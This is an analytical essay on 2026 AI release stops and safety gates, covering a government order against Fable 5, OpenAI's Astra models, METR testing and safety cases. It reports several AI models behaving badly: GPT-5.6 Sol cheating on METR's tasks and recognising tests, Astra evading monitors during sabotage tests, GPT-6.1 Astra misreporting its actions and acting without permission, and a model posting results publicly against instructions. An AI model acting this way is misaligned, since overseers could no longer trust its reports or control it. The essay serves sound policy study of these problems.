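On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Stan (2026) writes in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this appears to be the first time Washington forced a commercial AI product offline.

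The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials provided only verbal evidence.

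Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. It names eight models, including Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, disabling Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. But these tests covered only the flaws in the Amazon report. Officials may have feared that the same method would work on harder targets, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter.

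The government's public account is much less detailed. GovConWire quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That describes preclearance, which the president had expressly declined to authorise in his June 2 order.

On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, after 14 days. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. According to Paubox, CAISI tested it before Anthropic deployed it. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

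Anthropic made four broader commitments at the same time:

- Government partners will get early access to important new models and their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious ways of bypassing its safeguards.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this continued existing work. Neither side has made clear which commitments, if any, the government required, so another developer can't tell what it would have to offer to get a similar order lifted.

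The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a scale with four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on added ability. But it would presumably score high on ease of use, since it took little more than a request to fix some code. Without a rule for combining the scores, the scale wouldn't have been enough to decide whether to disable Fable 5.

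### A request about GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported on June 26. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

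The June 2 order made government review voluntary, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. But officials had just shown with Anthropic that they could take a model off the market overnight, which made refusal much riskier. When officials approve each customer rather than the model as a whole, they can also let one company use a valuable tool before its competitors.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a release stopped by a published rule. Once a model under development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing it, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can do either of two things without a person's help:

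- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In further testing, Astra built a chain of exploits that could take control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and OpenAI declared on September 1 that the model met the threshold.

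OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. That figure overstates the delay, because it would have spent some of the time preparing the release anyway. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until August 28, though the attack on Hugging Face was part of the reason.

The framework was clearer about when to stop than when to continue. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. An outside judge with the same evidence might not have accepted the remaining risk.

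### A gate on each request

OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to offer them to more defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got the model with tighter safeguards. Anthropic divided access similarly between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Limited access of this kind shifts much of the decision from whether to release a model to whether to answer each request. Mistakenly blocking a request usually wastes a few minutes, which is less harmful than keeping a model from everyone. Anthropic therefore accepts many false alarms, setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It used a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead.

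Safeguards' mistakes can be more disruptive when a model works alone for hours. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might interrupt long tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but the task stops for developers who use the model through their own software.

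Some dangerous requests will also get through. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts at Astra's rate, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and getting an answer from the model isn't the same as carrying out a successful attack. OpenAI also uses classifiers outside the model and refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky. Still, the calculation shows why a high refusal rate isn't enough by itself and why companies also look for patterns of misuse.

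A universal jailbreak would be worse than a narrow one because anyone who learned it could unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it restored the model, but thinks people will probably find some eventually. Withholding a model from most users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, doesn't depend on classifiers to stop those users from misusing it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

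OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, the company said it would not, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, including by using outside services when that might be unsafe.

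Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders can't tell from this how much dishonesty the company would have accepted, or how close the decision was. It is also unclear whether the model has been permanently withdrawn. Zeff describes the release as scrapped and Beaumont as delayed, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time.

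OpenAI lost a better product, but it still had a new flagship to sell because it had started releasing GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier. The decision would have tested the company's restraint more if it had had nothing else to offer.

The case also shows that a pass for one version is weak evidence about the next. On September 1, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best respected the limits people set for it. Before the end of the month, its successor had done worse on that measure. This supports rules such as the one in *SAGE*, under which a material change to a model cancels its approval.

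### Anthropic's November pauses

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers weren't good enough for them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

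Other accounts tie the six-week delay to a separate decision, although Johnson's headline suggests that it applies to the release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, while it raised its security standards and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. The hold on releases is supposed to last until the classifiers improve, and Anthropic will decide when they have.

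Anthropic held back a future product while recent ones were on sale, as also happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches.

### Stopped by the company or by the government

The export order is the only one of the six stops that the developer openly opposed. Anthropic said publicly that it believed Fable 5 was safe enough, but disabled it anyway. In the four self-imposed cases, the company held back something it had come to doubt. Those cases can't show what would happen if a developer were confident in a dangerous model, which is when an outside power to stop the release would matter most.

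OpenAI's rule let its staff know in advance which abilities would restrict Astra, whereas Anthropic couldn't have known that a narrow jailbreak would take Fable 5 off the market. Before launch, Anthropic had let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others test the safeguards. By the company's account, they spent thousands of hours in total. The results were good, but Fable 5 still came off the market three days after its release.

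The order concerned foreign nationals but also disabled the models for Americans, including people who used them for defence. The R Street Institute warned, according to TechCentral, that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official quoted by Paubox, welcomed the restoration of the models but criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind it.

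The government could instead block unsafe models through a clear statutory process, which Anthropic itself wants. The main obstacle is the quality of the body that checks the models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 to be extraordinarily strong. If so, the government disabled a model that its own experts considered well protected.

Outsiders know CAISI's view only from Anthropic's account of it. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre, which has since changed its name, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader in November, and two former officials said that its staff had been told to report informally to the White House. A release decision by such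 a centre could depend on politicians' discretion as much as Anthropic's decisions depend on the discretion of its executives.

### Does voluntary restraint work?

Two competing companies held back valuable models when no law required it, which is the best evidence for voluntary restraint. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company's restraint can also spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says the companies then become much more interested in those practices. Customers and journalists can put similar pressure on competitors.

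OpenAI restricted Astra a few months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, which fits that account. It also fits a simpler one, in which both companies built models that were dangerously good at hacking and responded to the same problem. OpenAI had set its Critical threshold before Mythos, so it had a reason to act even without Anthropic's example.

In November, OpenAI described a more systematic approach to holding models back, in which a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before public release. This is a hard gate inside the company, but OpenAI can change the process and says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

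Hatheway replies that a system isn't a safety regime if it depends on which chief executive is in charge. The events of August support her. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough to continue. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but no one outside either company had the power to decide. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

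Tech Trenches raises the more practical problem that outsiders can't verify the pause in training. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November, and nobody outside will see the training begin. The post is sceptical but still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because the company also told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A confidential register of planned training and release dates would make future claims like this easier to check, much as clinical trial registries exposed missing results.

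Companies also choose which decisions the public hears about. Announcing that they held a model back makes them look careful, but they have little reason to announce that they released one despite their staff's doubts. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from Anthropic's safety reports. Six known cases from two companies therefore can't show how often developers stop when they should.

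No one can observe what the withheld models would have done. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused a serious incident within a week, or it might only have annoyed a few users by exceeding its instructions. Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the government's order, and Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, but three days is too short to tell whether the order prevented any.

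## Whether pre-release tests can carry a gate

Fable 5 came off the market despite thousands of hours of outside testing. A gate that relies on such tests can fail if the tests don't measure the danger or the testers run out of time. The gate can also come too late if the harm begins before anyone applies to release the model.

### Scores that depend on the scorer

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

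In June 2026, METR (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
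| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper bound of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

Suppose a gate blocked any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual counting rule and fail under the other two. The usual rule lowers a model's score when it cheats, so a dangerously capable model could pass a safety gate because it cheated. A regulator would have to choose the counting rule before anyone saw the results. Otherwise, the developer would argue for whichever rule let its model through.

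METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust, but other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR therefore didn't believe the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had supplied those other scores, so the conclusion is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

An imprecise test can still be good enough for a gate. METR had earlier put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but the whole range is far below a gate set at 40 hours. Precision matters more as models approach the limit, because the result then depends most on the longest tasks, where METR has the least data.

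### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only when tested. If half of all dangerous models did this, a test that would otherwise catch 70% of them would catch 35%, and the threshold in the earlier example would double to 5.4.

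Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle the question, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

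The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The company also wants to hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. These measures are sensible, but a model that recognised a test without mentioning it could go undetected and stay below the threshold.

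A model can also fail in ways that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it got round restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and once it published results on a public website after OpenAI told it to post them only internally. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed this kind of behaviour.

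OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that developers should expand access gradually.

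This is a good argument for conditional release, but it doesn't show that tests before release are useless. Internal use was a test, and OpenAI could act on the result because it had kept access limited and could withdraw it. The limits didn't give complete protection, because other people had copied the published results before OpenAI took them down.

### How long outside testers get

The EU's code of practice says at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic-risk evaluations. Outside testers usually get much less time. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that was researched with an AI model and spot-checked. It covers only models with a published testing duration.

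| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
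| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the European standard, because METR first received a version of the model four weeks before release. Testers often receive an earlier version than the public does, so even a full 20 days may leave the last changes unchecked.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. Anthropic released the model on schedule. Requiring Apollo's signature would have delayed the release, but a review with a 12-day limit would not have.

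By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide dangerous abilities. This gives CAISI better access than an ordinary customer has. But the number of evaluations doesn't show how many different models CAISI examined, or whether it had enough time for each.

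A company can release several models within weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article on an aggregation site, reports that Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. A team that tested them one at a time, spending 20 business days on each, would need 16 weeks to test what Google released in about five.

More staff could fix much of this. If five developers each submitted ten models a year, testing every model for 20 business days would take 1,000 team-days, or about four teams working full time. The real number would be higher because releases cluster and each model needs specialists in several fields. A shortage of testers is a reason to hire more of them before a gate takes effect, but it is weak evidence about whether a well-staffed gate would work.

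### Harm before release

No gate at public release could have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued 18 months earlier that, even before release, a company's own staff can misuse a model, the model can act against the company's wishes, and thieves can steal its stored weights. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms, but wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to test for danger earlier.

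Current rules depend more on whether a model is released than on how much risk it poses. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that its process for assessing and reducing systemic risk applies to models it has deployed externally, and only "in some cases internally".

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a gate at public release could make things worse. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to automate its research, and the model has harmful aims. It could pass those aims on to a more capable successor before the public sees either model. By the time the successor reaches the release gate, it might be able to deceive its testers, and the company would be under great pressure to release it. Meanwhile, the delay would keep outsiders from learning what the best models can do and leave control of the most powerful AI with a few people.

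The post is tentative and lists several objections. Delaying a model that could help with a biological attack probably reduces the risk in the short term. Public release also lets competitors use the model to speed up their own research, which the post describes as plausibly the biggest disadvantage. And delaying release might make it politically easier to slow internal use later.

Where a gate should go therefore depends on the harm. A criminal who wants a model's help with an attack normally has to wait for its release, so a gate at release is early enough. If the danger is that a model escapes during training or corrupts its successor, the check has to come before the model could do either.

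### A wait before a model builds its successor

A fixed waiting period is one way to move the gate earlier. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves the capabilities of future AI. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He wants Congress to require it and to let a qualified agency extend it.

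Anthropic's rule restricts one use of a model, and the company could release the model to the public during the wait. That would partly answer the objection in AI Futures Notes, which would prefer developers to release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that work.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from extremely capable AI. On that assumption, Anthropic's waits would total 84 days, and the waits Amodei recommends would total 360 to 540 days. Both totals are too high if the company would have spent some of the time on other work anyway.

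Software developers already use fixed waits against a simpler danger, malicious updates. GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the code a project relies on, now waits at least three days before suggesting a new version. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) describes a review of 21 attacks in which the malicious version was usually caught within hours, so a short wait would have stopped most of them. The wait does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. Security fixes are exempt from the wait, as safety work is under Anthropic's rule.

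Dependabot's wait is useful because other people examine the new version in the meantime. If Anthropic keeps a model to itself for 14 days, only its own staff and invited testers can find a fault. A hidden aim is also more like a dormant backdoor than like malware that becomes apparent in two hours. A waiting period gives people time to test the model, but unless the model must also meet a condition, the period ends whether or not they have learned anything.

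A delay can be productive when staff have specific work to do. Anthropic says postponing the training of its next model helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how many were serious.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case makes release depend on meeting a condition rather than only on reaching a date, as a waiting period does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI, mainly with internal deployment in mind.

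OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes an even earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. The accompanying guidelines recommend records that agents can't alter and a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

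A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The hypothetical developer with 140 failed attacks and 60 still to run could tell a tester that nobody had found a problem, but in a safety case it would have to explain why 140 attempts were enough.

OpenAI had already tried something similar in August, when it held back a large training run and gathered evidence from smaller runs first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also introduced a rule for runs already under way. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which OpenAI evidently considered affordable.

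The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. Safety cases also risk becoming long documents that reviewers can't follow, as happened with Boeing's MCAS. A safety case can stop a run only if someone can reject it and keep the run on hold, a decision OpenAI still makes internally.

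### Weak tests, gates and reports

System cards rely on the same poor tests as gates, so the tests' flaws alone are not a reason to reject a gate. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would be no more accurate in a system card, and the developer would still have to decide whether to release the model.

A report has one advantage over a gate because it can print all three estimates, while a gate has to reduce them to a yes or a no. Like the "evidence dilemma", this is a stronger objection to a fixed pass mark than to a power to stop a release.

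The kind of error a test makes also matters. In the worked example, a test that caught only 20% of dangerous models and wrongly failed 10% of safe ones needed a loss ratio above 9.5 to justify a gate. If it wrongly failed only 1% of safe models, the threshold would drop to about 1. Demonstrations of dangerous abilities are closer to this second case. A model that has built a working exploit has shown that it can, while one that has failed may only have needed better instructions or more time. A false alarm is still possible, because an ability may add little danger if other available models have it too, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5.

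Tests can therefore justify stopping a model more often than they can justify approving one. The table applies this to the main risks as of late 2026.

| Risk | What a test can establish | Good enough for a gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattacks | That a model can carry out particular attacks | Yes to stop a release; a pass needs a wide margin |
| Known ways round safeguards | How often each one works | Yes, but only for those methods |
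| Help with biological weapons | What a model knows and will explain, but hardly how far this would help someone in a laboratory | Yes to require stronger safeguards; weak grounds for a pass |
| Automated AI research | A rough range of abilities | Only when the whole range is far from the limit |
| Escape from a test environment | Whether known routes out are closed | Yes as a condition for training, alongside monitoring |
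| Hidden harmful aims | Little, if the model may recognise the test | No, a pass means very little |

The table omits new forms of misuse because nobody can test for a method they haven't imagined. Ziosi and colleagues say ways of anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its instructions and the tools people connect to it.

Even when tests can't show that a model is safe, a gate can require precautions that an inspector can check. OpenAI now says that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it tests its training environment's barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. An inspector could confirm that the internet connection is closed and that monitors can pause a training run, even if nobody can yet determine what the model would do without these precautions.
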